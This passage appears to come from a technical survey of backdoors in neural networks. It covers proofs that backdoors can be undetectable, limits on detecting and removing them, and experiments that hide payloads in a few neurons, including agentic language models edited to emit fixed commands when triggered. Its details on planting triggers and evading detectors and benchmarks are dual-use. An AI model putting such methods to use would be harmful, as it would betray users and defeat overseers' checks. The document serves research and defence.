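They also ran three existing detectors, which had a mean advantage of 0.12. This figure slightly overstates how well the attack evades detection, because one detector, FeatureRE, flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine settings. Without it, the mean is 0.18. The highest advantage was 0.50, in two settings. In one of them, UNICORN flagged five of ten backdoored models and none of the ten clean ones. A split like that would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so one such case among 27 comparisons is not surprising. The trial shows that these three detectors are unreliable against this attack, but it is too small to show that they are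 useless.

### Testing the claim of undetectability

The theorem compares the backdoored model with a noise-added copy of the original, not with the original, so anyone who has the original weights can still subtract them and see that the model has changed. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise is harmless, because the noise-added copy gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to almost 100% of test images. A sound detector should therefore pass that copy as clean. A detector that flags the backdoored model must then also flag some clean models.

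That argument is correct for a detector that tests only how a model behaves, but a real inspector can use other evidence. Few people add random noise to a classifier's last layers before publishing it, so a test for such noise might catch the attack and raise few false alarms. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it doesn't compare the backdoored model with the models that people normally publish.

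The theorem also appears not to cover the experiments, even by its own definition of undetectability. If no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from its noise-added copy, then an accuracy test can't either. But for ResNet-18 on house numbers, the noise-added copies averaged 94.3% accuracy with hardly any variation between runs, while the backdoored models averaged 85.2%. An inspector with some labelled images and a good idea of the expected accuracy would catch most of the backdoored models.

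The planted signal is also much stronger than the theorem allows. For ResNet-18, d is 512, k is 22 and, on the two datasets with ten classes, t is 10, so the theorem needs θ to be far below about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report values of θ between 419 and 1,164 times k, which is at least 9,200. At that strength, the signal contributes about 18 times as much to the squared length of an altered column as all the noise meant to conceal it. An inspector who knows the original weights, as the theorem allows, could subtract them and find that the changes to the ten columns lie almost along a single line.

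Choudhary and colleagues answer that θ did not grow faster than k from one architecture to another, and they consider this compatible with the theorem. But the theorem requires θ to become small relative to its threshold, so it isn't enough for θ to stay a fixed multiple above it. Tests on networks of one size can't refute a theorem about what happens as layers grow ever wider. Still, the theorem gives the tested backdoors no real protection from detection, and a weaker signal that satisfied the condition might not produce a working attack.

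### Undetectable even with unlimited computing time

All the results so far leave open that a slow enough algorithm could find the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical version, in which computing time makes no difference. It applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix that turns n inputs into a smaller number m of outputs, with normally distributed entries that training never changes.
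- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so that inputs to these layers that are far apart also give outputs that are far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor exploits the compression in the first layer. Take a layer with three inputs, one output, and weights 3.1, 1.9 and 1.2. Adding 1 to the first input and subtracting 1 from the other two changes the output by 3.1 − 1.9 − 1.2 = 0. The inputs (5, 5, 5) and (6, 4, 4) both give 31, so every later layer computes the same result for them. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has 2ⁿ such patterns of plus and minus ones but only m outputs to cancel, so some pattern will change every output by at most roughly 2^(−n/m), up to a factor that grows much more slowly.

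Anyone can find the pattern when there are three inputs, but when there are thousands, finding a pattern on which the weights cancel nearly as well is as hard as the lattice problems behind the cosine backdoor. The dishonest trainer avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and then drawing random weights that almost cancel on it.

This also explains how the backdoor can be invisible to an inspector with unlimited time. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such patterns too, so an exhaustive search would find them in both kinds of model. The hidden function lies more in the trainer's advance knowledge of a pattern than in the network itself, and the search would not reveal which trainer had that knowledge.

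Bogdanov and colleagues measure undetectability by total variation distance, the largest advantage that any test could have. They prove that this distance is at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The bound is nearly the best possible for their method, because a simple test comes close to it. Forcing each row of weights to cancel on the pattern makes the weights slightly smaller. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the squares of an honest layer's weights add up to 1,000,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, while those of a backdoored layer add up to about 100 less. Checking this sum gives an inspector an advantage of only about 0.03, which is tiny for a single model but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If a company had backdoored thousands of models in this way, an inspector could detect this by pooling the evidence.

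The strength of the backdoor is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the owner applies the pattern. If the strength is above 1, the owner can bring two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength is at least of order 2^(n/m)/√(nm), divided by the distortion of the later layers. More compression therefore makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. In the example with 10,000 inputs, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is around 10²⁷ before distortion. Each later layer can reduce this by a factor of 100 with a common activation function, so ten layers might reduce it to 10⁷.

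Their demonstration is much smaller. They trained a network on 28 by 28 pixel images of clothing, and its first layer compresses 784 inputs to 256. The network turns each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple classifier using those lists was about 89% accurate. In their example, an ankle boot and its altered version get much more similar lists than two different ankle boots do. But at this size √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m)/√(nm) is only about 0.02, so the theorem guarantees neither useful secrecy nor useful strength. Bogdanov and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept and leave the exact statistical distance to future work.

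A separate test used single layers with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted pattern left a remainder hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search methods found. But planting a pattern this precise makes the layer statistically detectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test would detect it, but they have not proved this.

The payload is very limited. The owner can change any input at every position and get nearly the same output. This could help someone get an altered image past a system meant to detect the alteration, or create a false match. It doesn't let the owner choose the output or make the network carry out a different task. It may also have an honest use, since a company could later reveal the pattern to prove that it had trained the model, and checking the proof takes only two queries.

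### What reaches language models

Of these results, only the one by Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models, and it requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a steganographic function and honest developers who also release obfuscated models. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether a suitable trigger exists for text. The conditions of Bogdanov and colleagues exclude normal transformers, because transformers learn their first layer and their later layers aren't guaranteed to preserve distances. An ordinary image classifier also fails these conditions if it narrows to ten output scores, so the demonstration used a network with more outputs. None of these theorems shows that an inspector who can read the weights of a normally trained language model would be unable to detect a backdoor in them.

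| Result | Network type | Assumption | Kind of undetectability | What the hidden function can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Computational, black-box only | Give any answer the key holder chooses |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Lattice problems are hard (cosine units) or sparse PCA is hard (ReLU units) | Computational, white-box | Flip the classification (cosine) or raise the output (ReLU) |
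| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, including language models, if honest models are obfuscated too | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions, plus a steganographic function for text | Computational, white-box | Switch to any other program, even a second language model |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Sparse PCA is hard | Computational, white-box, but only against noise-added copies of the original | Send triggered images to one chosen class |
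| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random compressing first layer and later layers that preserve distances | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to keep outsiders from doing the same | Statistical, white-box, with an advantage of order √(m/n) | Make a heavily changed input look almost the same to the network |

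## Proofs that detection or removal can succeed

In the undetectability proofs, an inspector receives a model and must decide whether it has a backdoor. For users, it may often be enough to recognize a triggered input when one arrives, or to get a sound answer from the model whether or not it has a backdoor. Both are provably possible in some settings, though mostly for functions much simpler than a language model.

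### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game over a class of functions that label each input 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
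4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, and has to tell which.

The defender has white-box access and can draw more inputs from D, but the labels for those inputs come from the suspect function. The class is "ε-defendable" with a given confidence if some defense strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

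The trigger x* must be drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f. Otherwise, no defense could work even for a very simple class, in which each function outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose as f the function that outputs 1 on x*, and as f* a function that outputs 1 on some other input. The backdoor would then change the output on x* from 1 to 0. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an input that it labels 0, so no strategy could beat guessing.

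This is a substantial restriction, because real attackers choose their own triggers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a related model in which the attacker may choose the inputs but otherwise has less control. It also gives a defence for every task of bounded VC dimension.

### Relearning the function

If computing time is unlimited, VC dimension almost completely determines whether the attacker or the defender wins. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best achievable confidence is 1 minus a constant multiple of VC × ε, or one half if that is larger, where ε is the fraction of ordinary inputs that the backdoor changes. The defender therefore wins reliably only if ε is far smaller than 1/VC.

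To win, the defender draws a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the label of the input in question. Each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of containing an input whose label the backdoor changed. The defender repeats the prediction with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's label. For a class of VC dimension 10 and an ε of one in 100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time with a few thousand predictions.

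The strategy fails for a larger ε. Suppose D is spread evenly over as many points as the VC dimension, and the class can label them in every possible way. Flipping one label changes the function on 1/VC of the inputs. The new labelling is exactly as plausible as the old one, so examining the function can't show which was the original.

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. If a class has a fast learning algorithm, the same vote becomes a fast defence, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. The reverse is false, at least in an idealized model where every program can consult a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues take a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. Defence is trivial because no f* in the class is close enough to f for an attacker to use, but no fast algorithm can learn a random function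 from examples. They call this example contrived and had no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

### Decision trees and circuits

Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the honest tree and a leaf with a different label at depth b in the backdoored one. The two paths check at most a + b distinct bits, and every input that matches the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves. The trees therefore disagree on at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs.

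With ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. An honest tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of random inputs to depth 20 or beyond. The trigger is random, so a is almost certainly below 20, and b must then be above 20. The defender only has to check how deep the input went, which takes one run of the tree and no other examples, whereas any learning algorithm needs many.

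Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind "mechanistic" because it uses how the function reached its answer. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, that poses a problem for finding backdoors by looking for rarely active parts. In a logical formula with one planted wrong answer, every gate receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A part that almost never switches on appears only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form.

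For polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class broad enough to include obfuscated programs, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker starts from an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. After a trigger x* is drawn at random, the attacker "punctures" the key, so that it still computes the function on every other input but gives no usable information about the correct output at x*. The attacker then builds a circuit from the punctured key and a wrong output for x*, and obfuscates it. This backdoored circuit differs from the honest one on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. An efficient defender given both the circuit and the trigger can't detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

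Someone with the original key could spot the wrong answer immediately. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest studying defenders who know how a model was made. They are interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They find relearning unsatisfying for that problem because a similar learning process would have produced the behaviour in the first place.

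### Detection as a hypothesis test

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) return to judging whether a whole model is backdoored, assuming the attacker can only poison the training data. The attacker may replace a share γ of the N training examples with examples from another distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some clean examples. Its error is the probability that it misclassifies a model when backdoored and clean models are equally common, so guessing has an error of one half.

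Here, a "universal" detector is one fixed procedure whose error stays below some α for every allowed pair of clean and poisoned distributions. The two distributions in each pair hardly overlap, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β for small β. Detection is therefore easy for a detector that knows both distributions.

The no-free-lunch theorem covers universal detectors, which don't know the attacker's distribution. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, every such detector does no better than guessing on some pair of clean and attacker distributions. If there are a finite number K, detection requires a training set of size N of at least about √(βK ln(1/(2α))), even if the detector sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the bound for CIFAR10 is about 10^3,697 images, and the dataset has 60,000. The bound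 is achievable only for very small tables. For Iris, a classic set of 150 flower measurements, it is about 60.

A simple case helps explain the square root. Suppose clean records are spread evenly over a million possibilities and the attacker draws every record from a secret set of 1,000 of them. The detector doesn't know the set, so it can detect the attack only through repeated records. Twenty records from the secret set contain a repeat about 17% of the time. Otherwise, the detector can't tell the poisoned data from clean data.

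The theorem's reach is also limited because the definition doesn't require the poisoned data to produce a working backdoor, and the clean distribution need not resemble real photographs at all. A detector could fail on such pairs of clean and poisoned data and still catch every backdoor an attacker would want to plant. Pichler and colleagues do give one small example with a visible effect on the classifier. Their detector measures each example along a fixed direction and tests whether the results have the expected distribution. An attacker who knew the direction moved and relabelled about half of 150 points without disturbing that distribution. This changed the classifier's boundary, but the test did not flag the data (p = 0.24).

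The companion theorem guarantees that a detector with the training data and the exact clean distribution can succeed if α > 2K·exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²). With a tenth of the data poisoned and the same α and β, about 26,500 training examples are enough if there are ten possible examples, and 3.8 million if there are a hundred. Detection can also work in larger problems if clean examples alone are enough to learn what foreign data look like. In that case, a detector with the training data and enough clean examples does almost as well as one that knows the attacker's distribution. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attacker or the data, which seems right even if one discounts their worst cases.

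### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, skip detection and clean every model. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from random self-reducibility, a property of problems whose answer at any input can be computed from the answers at random inputs. For example, a program might be meant to add numbers modulo n but be wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat this with many choices of u and take the most common result, which is almost certainly correct, without looking for the errors.

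The procedure aims to turn a model's output into a "canonical" one, which is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. An attacker can choose only among accurate models, so that choice has almost no effect on the final output. The procedure requires only black-box access and two conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of labelled examples, and the true labels must follow a suitably simple pattern, which the user generally has to assume.

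Global mitigation produces an entire clean model. The known construction handles functions of n inputs, each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as x₁x₃. It is "Fourier-heavy" if every nonzero weight has magnitude at least some τ. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find which products have large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh, correctly labelled data. If the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², and the true labels are equally close to a Fourier-heavy function, the mitigator almost certainly finds the same products whatever the attacker did, so the attacker's choices do not affect the clean model. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy. Mitigation takes polynomial time for some Fourier-heavy functions that researchers conjecture no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random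 examples.

Local mitigation returns a clean answer for one input at a time. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1 and the true label of (x₁, x₂) is 10x₁ + 20x₂. A customer wants the label of (0.2, 0.1), which is 4, but the supplier has made the model output 50 everywhere within 0.05 of that point. This region covers 0.25% of the disc, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it.

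The mitigator never asks about the customer's point. It picks a random point, then another on the same line through the customer's point, and extends the straight line through the two answers. If the points lie at distances r and r′ and the model answers y and y′, the estimate is (r·y′ − r′·y)/(r − r′). Here are three rounds, in the last of which the mitigator happens to hit another wrong answer:

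| Random point | Another point on the line | Model's answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.35, 0.3) | 15 and 9.5 | 4 |
| (−0.4, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | −2 and 0 | 4 |
| (0.2, −0.7) | (0.2, −0.3) | −12 and 20 (should be −4) | 52 |

The median is 4, the true label. For the guarantee to hold, the other point on the line must also be spread evenly over the disc on its own, so the mitigator has to favour larger distances from the customer's point. Otherwise it would query too often near that point, where the attacker may have concentrated errors.

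The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs n, and the method uses no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch needs at least on the order of n. However, this magnifies small errors, because in many dimensions nearly all random points lie at similar distances from the target, and the method extends a line through two points that are close together. To guarantee an answer within δ, the model must be within δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, and inside that margin the attacker can still choose the answer. If the noise in the true labels is benign, an improved version that uses some labelled data reduces the growth in error from order n to order n^0.9 and gives answers that are right on average. A further version covers polynomials, but its error factor grows roughly like n to the power of the degree.

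Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also explain why the method can't work for every distribution of inputs. Feldman had earlier proved that, without any assumption about that distribution, querying a function lets a learner learn it essentially no faster than random examples do. Mitigation would then take as many resources as training a new model.

### Noise and verified training

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues that introduced undetectable backdoors also proposes remedies. One is to add random noise to an input many times and average the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has size σ in each coordinate, then for any model, even one built maliciously, moving the input a distance t changes the average by at most about 3.8t/σ.

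The defender must know the size t of the change the trigger makes, because keeping the effect below 0.25 requires a noise level σ of about 15 times t. This noise reduces accuracy. If the true labels change by at most L per unit of distance and inputs are evenly spread over a region of d dimensions, the average error rises by up to 2Lσ√d. With 10,000 dimensions and t = 1, this bound is about 3,100L, so the guarantee is useful only if the true labels vary very slowly. The user can measure the actual loss of accuracy, which may be much smaller. An attacker who knows σ can use larger changes, or build error-correcting codes into a signature trigger so that it survives the noise.

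Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that noise is no defence against a malicious supplier. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two claims concern different guarantees. Noise makes the model treat nearby inputs alike, so a small change can't flip the answer, but it doesn't make the answer correct. In the disc example, averaging over points very close to (0.2, 0.1) would still give 50.

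The other remedy is for the trainer to prove that the agreed algorithm ran correctly. Inserting the cosine backdoor requires tampering only with the random numbers, so the proof must cover those too. The customer can supply them, the trainer can prove that they were drawn properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. This remedy also suits only a customer who rents computing power and already knows which algorithm to run, because someone who hires a company for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data, since a verified run on that data still produces a backdoored model.

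### Comparing the assumptions

| Result | What the defender must find out | Who picks the triggered input | What the defender relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, undetectability | Whether the model has a backdoor | The attacker | Knowing the honest training algorithm (not enough) |
| Pichler and colleagues | Whether the training data were poisoned | The attacker | Few possible examples, or knowledge of the attack |
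| Christiano and colleagues | Whether this input is the trigger | Chance, from ordinary inputs | A class of functions that is easy to learn or inspect |
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | A trustworthy answer or model | The attacker, within the known input region | True labels with a simple structure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, noise | A stable answer | The attacker, up to a known distance | Slowly varying true labels, to keep accuracy |
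| Goldwasser and colleagues, verified training | Whether training ran as agreed | The attacker | Sound randomness and clean data |

Much of the difference comes from the task itself. With the signature backdoor, a defender who has located the checking circuit can't find a triggered input but can recognize one when it arrives. Obfuscation prevents the defender from recognizing it, and both the white-box backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues and the impossibility result for circuits use obfuscation.

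Where triggers come from matters at least as much. Christiano and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the backdoor in the linear classifier with one free weight, from Manoj and Blum's setting, even though the classifier belongs to a class that is easy to learn. The trigger never occurs among ordinary inputs, and the model's answers on those inputs don't depend on the free weight. Relearning might still catch the backdoor in practice, since many learning methods leave a useless weight at zero. The guarantee for local mitigation doesn't cover this backdoor either, because it requires inputs that vary in every direction. Most practical triggers, including Gaperon's Latin phrases, are chosen because they are rare in ordinary data.

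The last difference is how much is known about the correct labels. Choudhary and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers and recommended more work on removal without detection. The existing theorems don't guarantee that such removal would work on their classifiers, because nobody has shown that the labels of photographs are close to a linear, low-degree polynomial or Fourier-heavy function of the pixels.

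## Experiments that write a hidden function into a few chosen neurons

Placing a subnetwork in chosen neurons is the most direct way to measure how small a hidden function can be in a network that people use, because the attacker can count the neurons. The theorems on undetectability, detection and removal don't show this. The early experiments used image classifiers, and the recent ones use language models, including some that run commands on a computer.

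### Overwriting a narrow path

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, considered an attacker who can write to a model file on a victim's device and knows the network's architecture but not its weights. They trained a tiny network to respond strongly to a trigger and hardly at all to ordinary images. They then wrote this network over a narrow path through the victim's network, disconnected the path from the neurons around it and connected its output to the attacker's chosen class.

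The neurons of a convolutional network form channels, each detecting one feature across the whole image. A path one channel wide was usually enough, and in the VGG-16 network it took up less than 0.05% of the model's capacity. The table gives the median of ten attacks for each network. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Network | Attack success rate (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
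|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | VGG-16 | 100.00 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65 | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92 | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00 | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91 | 13.56 |

The success rates hardly differ, but the loss of accuracy varies more than fiftyfold. Much of this loss probably comes from isolating the path rather than from the function itself. A layer that connects 512 neurons to 512 others has 262,144 weights. A path one neuron wide uses one of them, but isolating it erases another 1,022, or 0.4% of the layer. In a layer that connects 16 neurons to 16 others, isolating the path erases 30 of 256 weights, or 12%. This fits the results on CIFAR10, since VGG-16 has 64 to 512 channels per layer and ResNet-110 has only 16 to 64. MobileNet-V2, a compact network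 for phones, lost the most accuracy on both datasets.

An isolated path works the same way whatever the other weights are. Qi and colleagues attacked ten separately trained CIFAR10 networks of each architecture, with a success rate of at least 99% every time. But an attacker who can't read the weights can't tell which channels matter most to the network, so the damage varied a good deal between attacks on the narrower networks.

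The hidden function also worked outside the digital test set. The network chose the attacker's class in all twelve example photographs of everyday scenes with a physical trigger, with 100% confidence in eleven and 64% in the other. The researchers selected these examples, so they show that a physical trigger can work but not how often it does.

### A module outside the network

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this damage by leaving every original weight unchanged and attaching a separate module of 32 neurons. This resembles the two-network design that Gu and colleagues had rejected in *BadNets*. By contrast, the hidden tasks that Guo and colleagues unlocked with a secret key shared all their weights with the public task.

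Tang and colleagues describe a backdoored model with the equation y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x)). Here f is the original model, g is the payload, and h is a switch that should be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If h is exactly 0 on every ordinary input, the output is f(x) and clean performance is unchanged. In Qi's attack, the switch may work just as well, but writing it into the network damages f.

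The module recognized 4,368 triggers, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own trigger. The attack success rate was 100% on all four image datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. Training on poisoned images did much worse when used to insert several backdoors at once. On German traffic signs, its success rate fell from 97.4% with one target class to 52.3% with eight, and the accuracy loss rose from 0.3 to 2.4 points.

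The added module is an obvious weakness. Anyone who compares the model's architecture with the published design will find it, and the module is lost if a victim loads the weights into their own copy of the network. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers a similar attacker, who can change only a sparse autoencoder inserted at one layer of a language model. A sparse autoencoder is an analysis tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once.

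### Building on neurons that already respond

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin inserted a backdoor into a trained network by editing its weights directly, without changing its architecture or connections. They chose neurons that already responded slightly to a given trigger but had little effect on the output. They then strengthened these responses and used them to raise the score of the target class.

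The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on four image datasets, and accuracy fell by no more than about 3 points. Unlike Qi's attacker, this one must be able to read the weights and run the model on sample images, but 50 to 250 images were enough. On CIFAR10, the attack reached 100% success with 50 images, while poisoning the training data required at least 1,000 examples to do about as well. The edits took from a few minutes to an hour.

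Hong and colleagues also found that they could silence about 90% of a network's channels, one at a time, and lose less than 5% in accuracy each time. This is direct evidence that a working network has spare capacity, though silencing many channels together would do more harm.

An attacker who edits by hand can also prepare for known defences. The success rate was still 88% to 100% after further training on clean images, and 81% to 96% after pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. Hong and colleagues conclude that no defence can stop every backdoor of this kind, though they accept that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect the backdoor. They argue by analogy with finding malicious code in a compiled program, where no automatic tool catches everything. The NP-hardness of verifying networks supports their argument, but like the result of Guo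 and colleagues, it applies only to the worst case.

### Six or seven neurons in a language model

In a language model, the payload can be a sequence of tokens instead of one label. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, planted fixed sequences in three models, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. All three can work as agents, which means a surrounding program runs any commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Opus 4.5, found the paper's central idea in February 2026, and the researchers then developed and tested it.

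The attack reuses dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if silencing it hardly changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary inputs. They measure the change by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they become more different. Nemotron has more than 12,000 neurons in its last feed-forward block. Silencing 128 of them gave an average divergence below 0.001, and the same was true of Qwen. By a standard inequality, someone who saw a single next token could then tell the silenced model from the original with an average advantage of at most 0.022.

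The attacker rewrites one dormant neuron for each payload token. Each neuron should respond only when the trigger is present and the model has already written the earlier payload tokens. It then raises the score of the next token. The last block suits this because no later layer can alter what its neurons add to the residual stream. If the stream is 4,096 numbers wide, seven neurons have about 86,000 weights, roughly 0.001% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

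Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough under two conditions. The internal states at the successive payload positions must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, and each payload token must be able to get the highest score. They also prove a limit on the damage to ordinary predictions, but only for inputs the attacker took into account, and only if a linear rule can separate those inputs from the triggered states. The last condition is plausible, because simple linear classifiers distinguished triggered from ordinary contexts with more than 96% accuracy in all three models.

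Whether fewer neurons could be enough depends on the payload. Each neuron can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, so if seven tokens each need an independent change, the attacker needs at least seven neurons. But some tokens may be able to share a change, so the payload's length alone doesn't determine the minimum.

### Success, leakage and intact behaviour

Zeng and colleagues tested triggers in the user's request and triggers that appeared later, in the model's own text or in a tool's output. The results below are for the later triggers in two of the models. "Change" is the average KL divergence between the original and edited models on inputs without the trigger.

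| Model | Edited neurons | Training examples | Attack success rate (%) | Leakage (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 | 0 | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 | 0 | 0.0024 |

More data mainly protected normal behaviour in Nemotron and mainly improved the attack in Qwen. The attacker needs more than the 23 examples, of which only seven contained the trigger, because Zeng and colleagues had already chosen the neurons using the larger dataset and selected the training settings with about 1,200 further examples.

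The gap between the two models may also have less to do with their size than it seems, because the tests on Nemotron used a single agent program, while those on Qwen included a program absent from training. On new recordings of the training tasks, the Qwen backdoor succeeded 98.2% of the time, about 14 points higher than in the final test, so a backdoor that works almost perfectly where the attacker developed it can be much less reliable elsewhere.

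The tables of success and leakage report results on recorded text. At each position, the model receives the recorded text so far and predicts one token. This makes leakage hard to observe. If the model wrongly predicts the first payload token, its next input still contains only the harmless recorded text, which shouldn't activate the neuron for the second token. If the model were generating freely, the wrong token would become part of its input, and it might go on to complete the payload.

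Zeng and colleagues let the edited Nemotron write freely, for up to two responses per context. The attack success rate was about 99% for both kinds of trigger. Leakage was zero for triggers in the request and 0.14% for triggers that came later, or three cases in 2,169. These runs were short, and an agent doing longer tasks would have more chances to misfire. They did not run a comparable test on the two larger models.

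An attack with zero leakage can still change normal behaviour. In the first version of the attack, the researchers calculated the new weights without gradient training. For later triggers in Nemotron, that version leaked in none of the recorded contexts but changed ordinary predictions by 2.82. A few hundred training steps on the edited neurons reduced this change to 0.0022. This training improved ordinary predictions in every setting but made the attack less successful in some.

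Without any trigger, Qwen scored slightly lower on benchmarks after the edits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the original model solved 41 of 88 tasks and the two edited versions solved 37 each. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, average accuracy fell from 61.7% to 57.5% in one version and 60.4% in the other. On AIME 2026, it went from 65.8% to 65.4% and 65.8%. Differences of this size could easily be chance, but nine of the ten scores fell and none rose, so a small real loss is also possible. Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks", which is fair for a user who has only the edited model and no exact score to compare it with.

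### Fixed outputs and different formats

The edited neurons reproduce one fixed sequence and can't adapt it to the situation. But even a short command can start a longer program stored elsewhere, so the possible damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

Each agent program expects commands in its own format, so a fixed sequence may fail if the attacker doesn't know which program will run the model. Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with one edit to Qwen. They edited 60 neurons instead of six and trained on 15 formats, with 36 or 37 triggered examples of each. The complete output was correct in 74.8% of cases for one program whose format was in the training data and in 26.2% for another. For a program whose format was not in the training data, it was correct in 22 of 55 cases (40.0%).

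Most of the errors were in the formatting. Of the 96 failures in the lowest-scoring program, 88 had every command token right but contained errors in the surrounding punctuation or other fixed text. More examples might well fix this. But the test needed ten times as many neurons for a much less reliable result. This suggests that fewer than ten neurons are enough only when the attacker knows exactly what the output must look like.

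### Near-misses and the size of an edit

A trigger detector may also respond to text other than its trigger. Zeng and colleagues found that linear classifiers could predict better than chance whether a trigger would appear later in the text. The surrounding text gives clues, and the edited neurons may partly respond to these. The leakage tests used ordinary inputs and were not designed to include phrases that closely resemble the trigger.

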